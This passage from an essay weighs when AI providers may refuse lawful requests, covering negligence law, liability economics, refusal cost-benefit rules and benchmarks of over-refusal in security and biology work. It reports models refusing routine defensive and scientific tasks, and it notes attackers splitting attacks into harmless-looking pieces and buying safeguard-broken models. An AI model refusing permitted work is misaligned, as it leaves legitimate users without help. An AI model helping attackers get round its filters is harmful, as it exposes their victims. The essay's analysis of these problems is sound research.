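None of these difficulties stops a provider from closing an account, which it can do without going to court, proving a breach or measuring its loss. The customer would have to sue, probably for breach of contract, and the company's terms reserve the right to suspend access. Henderson and Lemley accept that this makes terms easier to enforce in practice for models that the developer hosts. It also means that judges are least likely to examine the provider's most effective sanction.

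### Laws that push the other way

Some legislators have proposed a "right to compute". The first state law to create one, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), protects people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes, and it expressly includes machine learning. It limits only "government actions", which it defines as measures by state and local bodies, so a Montana customer whom Anthropic refuses has no claim under it. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the right in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

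The Act may even favour the provider. It protects the use of computing resources by their "owner or invitees", and the provider owns or rents the servers. It also excludes certain chatbots from its definition of critical AI if they have an acceptable use policy, though that policy need only prohibit content that is already unlawful.

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* names New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota as other states that have considered similar measures. New Hampshire's House passed a bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The House had already rejected a proposed constitutional amendment in January, as LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026) records.

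US banking policy offers a closer model for limiting provider discretion. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against banks refusing customers because of their politics, their religion or a lawful business the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order calls for decisions based on an individual, objective assessment of risk, and directs regulators to look for past violations and remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. That October, two of those regulators proposed a rule to stop their staff from pressing banks to drop customers because of reputation risk.

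Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic could probably keep much of its Red Team Access process, which checks each applicant's competence and controls. Its general ban on designing weapons would be harder to defend, because it applies to licensed manufacturers regardless of their record. However, the banking order does not cover AI providers, and it works through regulators that already license and inspect banks. The US government has no comparable system for AI companies, so it would probably need new legislation to copy the approach.

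European law puts more conditions on how companies write and apply their terms. Under EU consumer law, a contract term may be unfair if it lets a seller end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. Geo-blocking rules limit when sellers can turn away customers from other member states because of their nationality or residence. The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to explain their restrictions and to enforce them in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. It is less clear that this last duty covers chatbots, because they generate their own text instead of storing or passing on what users write.

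Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models. As Klyman points out, the Act does not require them to enforce those policies or to restrict any particular use. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives them a legal reason to add safeguards. China goes further and requires providers to act against users' illegal activities, for example by issuing warnings, limiting functions or suspending service. None of these rules gives customers a general right to every lawful capability.

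### When supplying a lawful request can be negligent

The law can also give a provider a reason to refuse. In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. People generally have no duty to control what strangers do, but a supplier can be liable for giving something dangerous to a person it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a gun to a customer it knew to be drunk, who then shot his former girlfriend.

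The same principle can apply to information. In 1999 a man bought a woman's work address from Docusearch, an online information broker, then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that a broker must take reasonable care towards the people whose details it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. This duty applies even though many buyers have harmless reasons for wanting an address.

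A penetration tester and an intruder can send an AI provider identical requests for an exploit. Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose one such request in 10,000 leads to a $50 million attack that the provider could have prevented by refusing. The expected harm is $5,000 per request, even though the other 9,999 users did nothing wrong. If checking identities would prevent most of that harm for $50 a user, a court could find it unreasonable not to check. By this calculation, verifying users may be better than refusing all of them.

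An injured person would still have difficulty winning. The attacker might have got the same exploit from an open-weight model, so the provider's help may have made no difference. A court may also decide that the attacker's crime relieves the provider of liability, though this is less likely if the risk of that crime is what made supplying the help careless. Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. If ransomware shut down a hospital, a patient injured by delayed care would have a better claim than the hospital would for its lost income.

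Providers may invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others. It fits a chatbot poorly because the model produces the answer. This defence is also in some tension with the argument based on *Moody*, because a provider that calls a model's answers its own speech to resist a must-serve law will find it harder to describe them as somebody else's content when they cause injury.

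A provider that monitors users by reading flagged conversations can stop more misuse, but it also learns facts that a plaintiff could use to show that the harm was foreseeable. If its staff saw an approved tester start probing a hospital without its permission and left the account open, the earlier approval would be a weak defence. This gives Anthropic a legal reason to act on suspicion, as its new usage policy allows.

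## The case for restricting more than the law does

The risk of a lawsuit gives a provider a selfish reason to refuse some lawful requests. A moral argument for refusing them would apply even if no court ever held a provider liable. It has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Some lawful uses of AI models carry a risk of severe harm.
2. The law is slow to respond to new risks and mostly punishes people after the harm.
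3. Punishment deters poorly when an offender is hard to find or cannot pay.
4. The provider sees misuse first and can prevent it cheaply.
5. Nobody has a general right to the provider's help.
6. So the provider may refuse some lawful uses, and sometimes should.

The fifth premise alone nearly shows that a provider may refuse, but showing that a provider sometimes should refuse requires the other four.

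### Severe harm from lawful uses

The best current evidence of severity concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It had the network's security design reviewed and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (reported in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

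The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right test for this premise because it comes close to what customers would get if OpenAI stopped restricting cybersecurity requests, though it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do now. But the simulated network had no security staff watching it, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-defended company would probably be harder to break into.

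Other tests also show cyber capability rising sharply, with some limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The company delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

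The concern extends beyond hacking. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that the institute had found models far surpassing PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. A model can outperform experts at some tasks without being able to make a weapon, so this is weaker evidence of severe harm than the network test.

A provider often can't tell from a request whether the use will be lawful, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges. A tester with permission can use an exploit without hurting anyone, while a criminal can use the same exploit to break into a hospital. If a provider answers every request that could be lawful, it will also answer some criminals. Critics can reply that all this harm comes from uses that are already illegal, but honest users can cause harm too, for instance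 if a thief steals a testing firm's exploits.

### Slow law

A provider can change its filters much faster than a legislature can pass a bill, and AI capabilities can change a great deal while the bill is pending. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace continued, the length would grow more than thirtyfold during the two years a bill might take to pass.

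The obvious objection to restricting more than the law does is that legislators may have weighed a risk and deliberately left people free to take it. Legislation is also slow partly because opponents get a hearing. This is a good objection to Anthropic's ban on designing rifles, because legislatures have argued about guns for generations. It is a much weaker objection to restrictions on automated hacking, because legislators have had little time to consider a system that can break into a company network for $50. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that surveillance law has similarly not caught up with AI.

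Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power, as the US government did with the order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. But the suspension took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, while a provider can block a single account or a single kind of request.

### Weak deterrence

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard analysis of when the threat of paying damages is not enough. It compares making people pay for harm they have caused with controlling their conduct in advance. Which works better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes the harm can pay for it, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

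Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives an offender's expected payment as q × min(h, y), where h is the harm, y is the offender's assets and q is the chance that the offender has to answer for the harm. The payment is capped at y because nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose, for illustration, that a small testing firm with $1 million in assets carelessly releases an exploit that causes $1 billion of damage, and that there is a 20% chance of tracing the exploit to the firm. The firm's expected penalty is at most $200,000, or one five-thousandth of the harm. A $300,000 precaution would not be worth the money to the firm, even if it were certain to prevent the damage.

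Larger damages would not help. Shavell's *Liability for accidents* (2008) explains that a court can divide the damages by the chance of liability to make up for offenders who escape it. In this example the award would be $5 billion, but the firm would still lose only its $1 million, so its expected penalty would stay at $200,000.

The main objection to this premise is that there are other remedies for offenders who cannot pay, and Shavell lists several. One is criminal liability, since people with no money still fear prison. This works well against an offender the police can find, but poorly against an anonymous attacker in a country that won't extradite. Another is to require minimum assets, which would shut out freelancers and small firms. A third is vicarious liability, which makes someone with some control over the offender pay instead. If the AI provider were liable in this way, it would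 have a strong reason to refuse risky customers, so this remedy would itself lead to restriction.

Punishment works much better against a licensed arms maker, which has a known address and usually substantial assets. This premise therefore supports the rifle ban no more than the slowness of the law does.

Regulation in advance has its own weakness, because the regulator in Shavell's model cannot observe how much risk each party creates and so sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for people who pose little risk and too lax for those who pose a lot. A filter that treats a penetration tester and an intruder alike has the same fault. Regulation still works better than liability when offenders are unlikely enough to be sued or have few enough assets, or when all parties pose similar risks. Often it is best to use both, with a looser standard than regulation alone would need.

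Shavell was writing about state regulation, which a private company's refusal only partly resembles. Like regulation, refusal acts before the harm occurs and works whether or not the user could pay damages. But a regulator can bind a whole industry, while a customer refused by one provider can try another. Administrative costs also count against refusal, because a provider has to screen every user, whereas a court deals only with cases in which somebody has sued. Knowledge counts partly for refusal and partly against it, since the provider knows more about what its model can do but users know their own intentions.

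### What the provider can see and do

A provider that runs its own model can watch for misuse as it happens, while the police may learn of an intrusion only when a victim reports it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy plan, lists several responses short of closing an account, including blocking more requests, cutting quotas, making the user sign in again and moving the user to a lower level of access. OpenAI already has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

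The best argument against relying on what a provider sees comes from the same plan, in which OpenAI writes that attackers may already be using several models, accounts and platforms, and that no single laboratory will have the full picture. An attacker could have one company's model map a network and another's write the exploit, and neither company would see the whole attack. OpenAI proposes that laboratories share signs of abuse, which would help. But even a provider with a partial view is useful if it notices something before the victim or the police would.

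The claim that prevention imposes little burden is harder to defend, because the burden on users counts too. A refusal barely affects the provider, but a tester may lose a day's work because of it, and Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates.

### No general right to help

US law mostly leaves a provider free to choose its customers, but that doesn't settle whether refusing them is morally acceptable. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner gives a reason to think it often is. He holds that everyone should care about wrongdoing, whoever commits it, but that stepping in to stop another person's wrong usually takes more effort and achieves less than refusing to enable it. An AI company would need investigators in many countries to pursue ransomware gangs, but it can refuse to write their software on its own systems. So even people who doubt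 that companies have a duty to fight crime can accept that companies should avoid equipping criminals.

Need can still give someone a strong claim to access. If attackers are encrypting a hospital's records and only two or three companies sell a model good enough to help stop them, those companies could do serious harm by refusing, even if contract law lets them refuse. The hospital's claim comes from its urgent need and lack of alternatives, so someone who wants a working exploit out of curiosity has no such claim, even if the request is just as lawful. A provider can therefore make exceptions for urgent defensive work without accepting a duty to serve every lawful use. Whether a company should judge these claims is a separate question.

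### When the provider should refuse

A rule much like the courts' test of reasonable care can turn the argument into a decision. Let p be the chance that a requester misuses the help, H the harm if that happens, d the share of the harm that denial would prevent, and B the benefit lost per requester. The provider should restrict the help when

p × H × d > B.

The rule comes from comparing total losses. If the provider answers everyone, the expected harm per requester is p × H. If it refuses, the requesters lose B and the remaining harm is (1 − d) × p × H. Refusing leads to a smaller total loss when the harm it prevents, d × p × H, is greater than B. Shavell's model uses the same kind of test, minimising the cost of precautions plus the expected harm.

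Suppose, for illustration, that one requester in a million would misuse the help and cause $1 billion in harm, and that a refusal would cost each requester $50. The expected harm is then $1,000 per requester. If refusing would prevent 30% of that harm, it would save $300 at a cost of $50, so the provider should restrict the help. If attackers could easily get equivalent help elsewhere, refusing might prevent only 1% of the harm and save $10, so the provider should allow the request. The costs and benefits are equal when refusing prevents 5% of the harm.

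A provider can check requesters' identities instead of refusing everyone or answering everyone. Suppose the check costs each requester $20 and prevents 20% of the harm, and the lost benefit for professional testers is $400 instead of $50.

| Response | Expected harm that remains | Total cost per requester if B = $50 | Total cost per requester if B = $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
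| Refuse everyone | $700 | $750 | $1,100 |
| Verify users first | $800 | $820 | $820 |

With these numbers, refusal is the best policy for casual users, but for professionals it is worse than no restriction, and verification is best. This is a reason to run verification programmes for professionals alongside stricter defaults for everyone else.

The rule is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and p is usually a guess. If one requester in ten million were dangerous instead of one in a million, refusing would save $30 in the first example, and the answer would change. B is also easy to underestimate, because a tester who finds a flaw in a widely used program protects many people besides the one who made the request.

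The value of d depends on whether the safeguards work and on what attackers can get elsewhere. In OpenAI's own evaluation of attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, and a determined attacker can try more than once. Substitutes may also improve. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind, though it cautioned that they might not match the frontier's latest jumps. A restriction that passes the test today could fail it within a year, so providers should review restrictions regularly.

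A company may also apply the rule badly because the harm from its mistakes falls on other people, which makes its own profit a poor guide to either side of the inequality. If an attacker uses its model to shut down a hospital, the company may face bad publicity and lawsuits, but few people will hear about the testers it refused. That gives it a reason to restrict too much. But it also earns money from every customer and would probably pay only a small part of a $1 billion loss, which gives it a reason to restrict too little.

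Some people would reject measuring benefits and harms in dollars, because enough small conveniences could then outweigh a death. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as IHRB describes them, companies instead have a responsibility to respect human rights, look for risks to those rights and address harms linked to their operations. A provider following these principles might have to refuse to help with unlawful detention even if the customer would pay a great deal. But the principles offer little guidance on requests that are almost always harmless and very occasionally disastrous, so a provider still needs some way to weigh probabilities.

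### Whether the seller shares responsibility

The decision rule is based on what a refusal would achieve, but people who worry about complicity ask whether the seller takes part in someone else's wrong. A seller cannot be complicit if the buyer does nothing wrong, so selling to a lawful buyer usually raises no problem. Difficulties arise when an apparently honest buyer later commits a crime, or when a buyer does something lawful but wrong, such as using tear gas on peaceful protesters in a country that permits it.

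Gardner argues that accomplices and principals (the people who commit the wrong themselves) both make a causal difference, but accomplices make theirs through what the principal does. If an intruder uses an exploit from an AI model to shut down a hospital, the intruder is the principal, and the provider has contributed to the attack through the intruder's choice. The provider therefore still has to consider its own responsibility, even though someone else carried out the attack.

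Gardner takes being responsible for something to mean owing a justification or an excuse for it, which is different from being guilty. A provider that checked the intruder's identity and had no sign of trouble can credibly answer that it took reasonable care and that the same service helped thousands of defenders. If it noticed the misuse and did nothing, it has no good answer. As in negligence law, much depends on what the provider knew or should have found out, and a buyer's clean legal record is only part of that.

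Some philosophers also consider the provider's intentions. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, points out that many arms exporters foresee harm without intending it. They want to make money, and they do so even if rebels destroy the weapons soon after delivery. Most AI providers are in the same position, because a customer who never misuses the model is worth as much to them as one who does. This makes them less culpable than someone who wants an attack to happen, but it doesn't excuse them for ignoring a risk they could foresee.

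### "Someone else would supply it"

Sellers of dangerous goods often say that refusing a sale would make no difference because the buyer would go to a competitor, which Christensen calls the inconsequence argument. After Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that the police could have bought it from the United States. If a seller's responsibility depends on making the outcome worse, the argument looks like a complete defence.

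Proving that a sale makes no difference takes more than showing that other sellers exist. The seller also needs to know whether they could supply the same quantity at the same time and price, and whether their governments would let them. Christensen argues that sellers should start by presuming that a sale does make a difference, because buyers usually choose a supplier for some advantage such as price or quality. An official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence acts badly even if the sale turns out to have made no difference.

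The same presumption makes sense for AI. An attacker who pays for a leading model and risks being monitored, when free open-weight models are available, probably does so because the leading model works better. In the decision rule, this means that d is above zero. The size of d is an empirical question, and if d is very low, the seller's argument is mostly right about the consequences.

Some objections would remain even then. Christensen discusses one from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it still seems wrong for the traveller to accept. Christensen notes that most arms sales are different, because the traveller has to intend the death. He finds it more promising to object that the seller exploits people by treating their vulnerability to an oppressive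 government as a chance to make money. This differs from the work of a funeral director, who also earns money from other people's misfortune but does so by easing it.

Christensen's own reply is that the sale can also insult the people living under the buyer's rule, who can reasonably take it as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. This insult is a harm in addition to whatever the weapons do. The argument has some force against a company that openly sells surveillance tools to a repressive government, since the people being watched may know the company's name. It has little force for ransomware, because victims will rarely learn which model the attackers used.

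When a company withdraws from a business, the one that replaces it is sometimes worse. The Canadian oil company Talisman sold its stake in a Sudanese venture after human rights campaigners objected, and the buyer was an Indian company that was less open to such pressure. An AI provider could similarly argue that it should keep a doubtful customer because it monitors its users and the next provider may not. That can be a good reason, but it also suits the provider's interests, so the provider should be able to show that its monitoring has led it to restrict or close accounts.

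Providers can also make the inconsequence argument true by acting on it. Suppose that one provider refusing alone would prevent 1% of the harm, because its rivals would answer the request, but that all of them refusing would prevent 30%. With the illustrative figures above, each provider would calculate that refusing saves $10 and would go on selling, although a joint refusal would save $300. The providers could solve the problem by agreeing to refuse, but they might then face antitrust claims that the agreement is a boycott. A statute could bind all of them, so this situation is a stronger argument for new legislation than for any one company's usage policy.

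## What restrictions cost lawful users and what harm they prevent

A filter that seldom makes mistakes can still block far more honest users than criminals, because honest users are much more common. Suppose a provider receives a million requests for dual-use help, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 19,998 lawful ones, or about 210 lawful requests for each malicious one.

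A more sensitive filter would hardly improve this ratio, since it could catch at most five more malicious requests. Reducing the error rate on lawful requests would improve it much more, but the provider would have to cut that rate from 2% to less than 0.01% for the filter to stop more malicious requests than lawful ones.

The filter could still be worth having despite this ratio. If each wrongful block costs $50 in lost work, the 19,998 wrongful blocks cost about $1 million, or roughly $10,500 for each malicious request stopped. Under the rule that weighs prevented harm against lost benefit, the filter is worth having if each malicious request stopped prevents more than about $10,500 of harm on average.

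### What verification changes

Now suppose the provider verifies the users who make 80% of the lawful requests and exempts them from the filter. The filter wrongly blocks about 4,000 of the other 199,980 lawful requests. If five of the malicious requests come from verified accounts, the filter screens the remaining 95 and stops about 90.

| | Filter everyone | Exempt verified users |
|---|---|---|
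| Malicious requests stopped | 95 | About 90 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 19,998 | About 4,000 |
| Lawful requests blocked for each malicious one stopped | About 210 | About 44 |

The exemption avoids about 16,000 wrongful blocks, worth $800,000 at $50 each, and lets through about five more malicious requests. The savings exceed the added damage if each of those requests does $50,000 of damage, but not if each does $50 million. Providers therefore have a reason to keep blocking the most dangerous help even for verified users. The result also depends on how many attackers pass the checks. If 40 of the 100 malicious requests came from verified accounts, the filter would stop only 57.

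The example counts requests, but people can try again. If each malicious attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. An honest user can also rephrase a request, but an AI agent working alone may fail when blocked. If each step of a 50-step job had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the agent would be blocked at least once in 64% of jobs. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one version of a request will probably block similar ones, but a small error rate clearly affects long automated jobs more than single questions.

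### Refusals of security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,390 prompts collected from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from the defenders. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

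The models refused most often when the students needed to engage with an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weaknesses) and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned having authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Riskier requests could explain part of this gap, but when the researchers rewrote the first group without the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves made refusal more likely. Some caution about such claims is reasonable, since an intruder can type "I'm authorised" as easily as a tester can. This is another reason to check permission outside the conversation.

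These figures should be discounted somewhat because the models date from 2024, before providers had verification programmes for security work. The researchers also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer than 12.2%.

### Refusals of biology and medical work

Biologists who use AI agents for complex tasks can face much higher refusal rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. One routine task was a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One hazardous task was a request for help producing an unnamed protein that only the attached data identified as a toxin.

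The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model declined another 4%. The filters seem to have reacted to alarming words in the request and missed hazards in the data.

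Models answer plain questions much more often. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 144 harmless biology prompts and 398 that they thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.3% and 78.7%, and their refusals were concentrated on topics close to dangerous ones. A virologist might therefore run into the restrictions every day, even though a student revising for an exam would rarely notice them.

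Even a correct refusal in this test can hinder a lawful user. Of the 398 prompts, 149 covered dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of all the prompts, which is a good score for a public chatbot but would seriously obstruct a scientist without special access.

Models that refuse more requests aren't always better at telling safe ones from risky ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these 141 prompts. Each model's score was its refusal rate on the most dangerous versions minus its rate on the benign ones, so perfect separation would score 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often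 overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the dangerous requests.

That score counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct, which is doubtful. One such prompt asked for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist might want in order to neutralise the toxin. The score measures whether a model detects risk, but refusing can be wrong even when it does.

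Providers can sometimes make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, some weeks apart. Its refusal rate on prompts it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points.

The evidence on medicine is limited. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) found that some small models refused questions about growing psilocybin more often than questions about hazardous biology. Psilocybin is illegal in the United States but not toxic, and regulators there have given it a status meant for promising treatments. DeLeeuw did the work over a hackathon weekend, so it is only weak evidence that models may fail to distinguish what is illegal from what is dangerous.

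None of these percentages can replace the 2% in the worked example. The researchers chose biology prompts that sound risky or lie near a boundary, while a provider's ordinary traffic contains a much larger share of harmless requests. The tests also used models older than Fable 5 and GPT-6.

### The CDC's refused prompts

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the same problem in 2025, when Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC had been using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, a version tailored for government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the incident in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War.

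When Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the government and outside partners to enable uses that suited the CDC's mission and expertise. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident, but the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter.

The court's description doesn't include what the CDC asked or how many prompts Claude refused, so nobody can use it to estimate how much the refusals hindered the agency's work. But it shows that a default setting can lead Claude to refuse a customer with obvious credentials. Anthropic could change the setting once the right people knew who was asking. A small university laboratory would probably find it harder to get their attention.

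### Judging requests by content

Providers could also reduce wrongful blocks by writing better refusal rules. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should rate the technical content of each request on five dimensions, instead of banning whole topics or relying on users' stated intentions.

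| Dimension | What it estimates | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | A novice's; an expert's |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Negligible; essential |
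| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Almost never; routinely |

Requests about the same piece of software can differ widely on the first dimension. Checking the code for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for a flaw contributes much more. If the model also finds other systems with the same flaw and runs the exploit against them, it has done nearly the whole attack. A ban on the topic of software vulnerabilities would treat the last three requests alike.

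The other dimensions can separate requests that standard lists of attack techniques put in the same category. Linder and colleagues compare two users who want a script to run automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Windows users often have good reasons for this, and antivirus software would probably catch a harmful script. The Cisco request carries a higher offensive risk because it is rarer, takes more expertise, and targets a device with weaker detection.

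The framework leaves open how cautious a provider should be. The strictest sample policy allows answers only to requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while more permissive policies use all five ratings. A provider could therefore publish its ratings and its threshold separately, so critics could see whether they disagree with it about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

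Experts rated the prompts by hand, and they sometimes disagreed. A provider would have to train software to rate millions of requests, and that software would make its own mistakes. Linder and colleagues also consider the expected frequency highly subjective, because experts judge it based on where they have worked. Providers could estimate it better with data from their own traffic.

Rating requests one at a time can miss an attack divided into small pieces that each look harmless, a method attackers have already used. Rating content also cannot distinguish a tester from an intruder who sends the same request. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the framework with different levels of access for verified users.

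It seems wrong for providers to ignore a user's stated intentions completely. If a user announces a plan to attack a hospital, the provider has a strong reason to refuse, whatever the technical content of the request.

### What providers' threat reports reveal

Several AI companies publish reports on misuse they have found. In 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-backed group used Claude to organise attacks. According to ISACA, a professional association for information security and auditing, AI agents carried out 80–90% of each operation, and people intervened at only four to six key points. Linder and colleagues cite this case as an example of an attack divided into harmless-looking pieces.

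The case is evidence against the safeguards of the time, which let the group do a great deal. But it also supports the presumption that attackers accept the risk of being monitored because a leading model works better.

Trends in such reports are harder to interpret. The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined a year of Anthropic's threat data and found that the use of Claude to improve phishing messages had fallen by 8.6%. It inferred that attackers had moved on to more significant uses. They may equally have moved to other models, because less advanced models can now write a convincing email. The firm warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may avoid them, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

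### Open models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers are taking agent software designed for authorised security tests and running it on what the agency calls "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described underground markets selling custom models and models with their safeguards broken.

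Attackers can avoid a provider's restrictions by using open models or resold access. No provider can monitor or cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Someone who buys resold access is still using a provider's servers, so the provider can detect the misuse and close the account, although it has verified the wrong person's identity. Stronger account security and continued monitoring can therefore reduce resale, but not the use of open models.

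How much attackers lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far it trails the closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as high as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

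The gap between open-weight and closed models looks smaller on general abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, although Mozilla campaigns for open models. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Open models that lag closed ones by months can still be much less capable. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of six and a half months means that closed models can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as open models can. This figure is rough because it combines two different measures, and it applies only to an attacker who can use the closed model freely. An attacker with an ordinary account is limited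 by the closed model's safeguards, so an open model may already be more useful for some attacks.

Many attackers may not need the most advanced tools. A senior OpenAI official, quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, argues that even "capable mid-tier systems" can give malicious groups a real advantage. OpenAI uses this to argue against limiting advanced tools to a few approved partners, and it has a commercial interest in that position because it sells such tools. But the NCSC's account supports the official's factual claim. The agency found that the recent attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

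### Harm prevented, delayed and moved

A refusal can have three different effects on an attack, and a count of blocked requests mixes them together.

| Effect on the harm | What the attacker does next | What the refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Gives up, or fails with weaker help | The victim is safe from this attack |
| Delayed | Waits until open models are good enough | Defenders gain time |
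| Moved | Gets equivalent help elsewhere at once | Little, apart from some trouble for the attacker |

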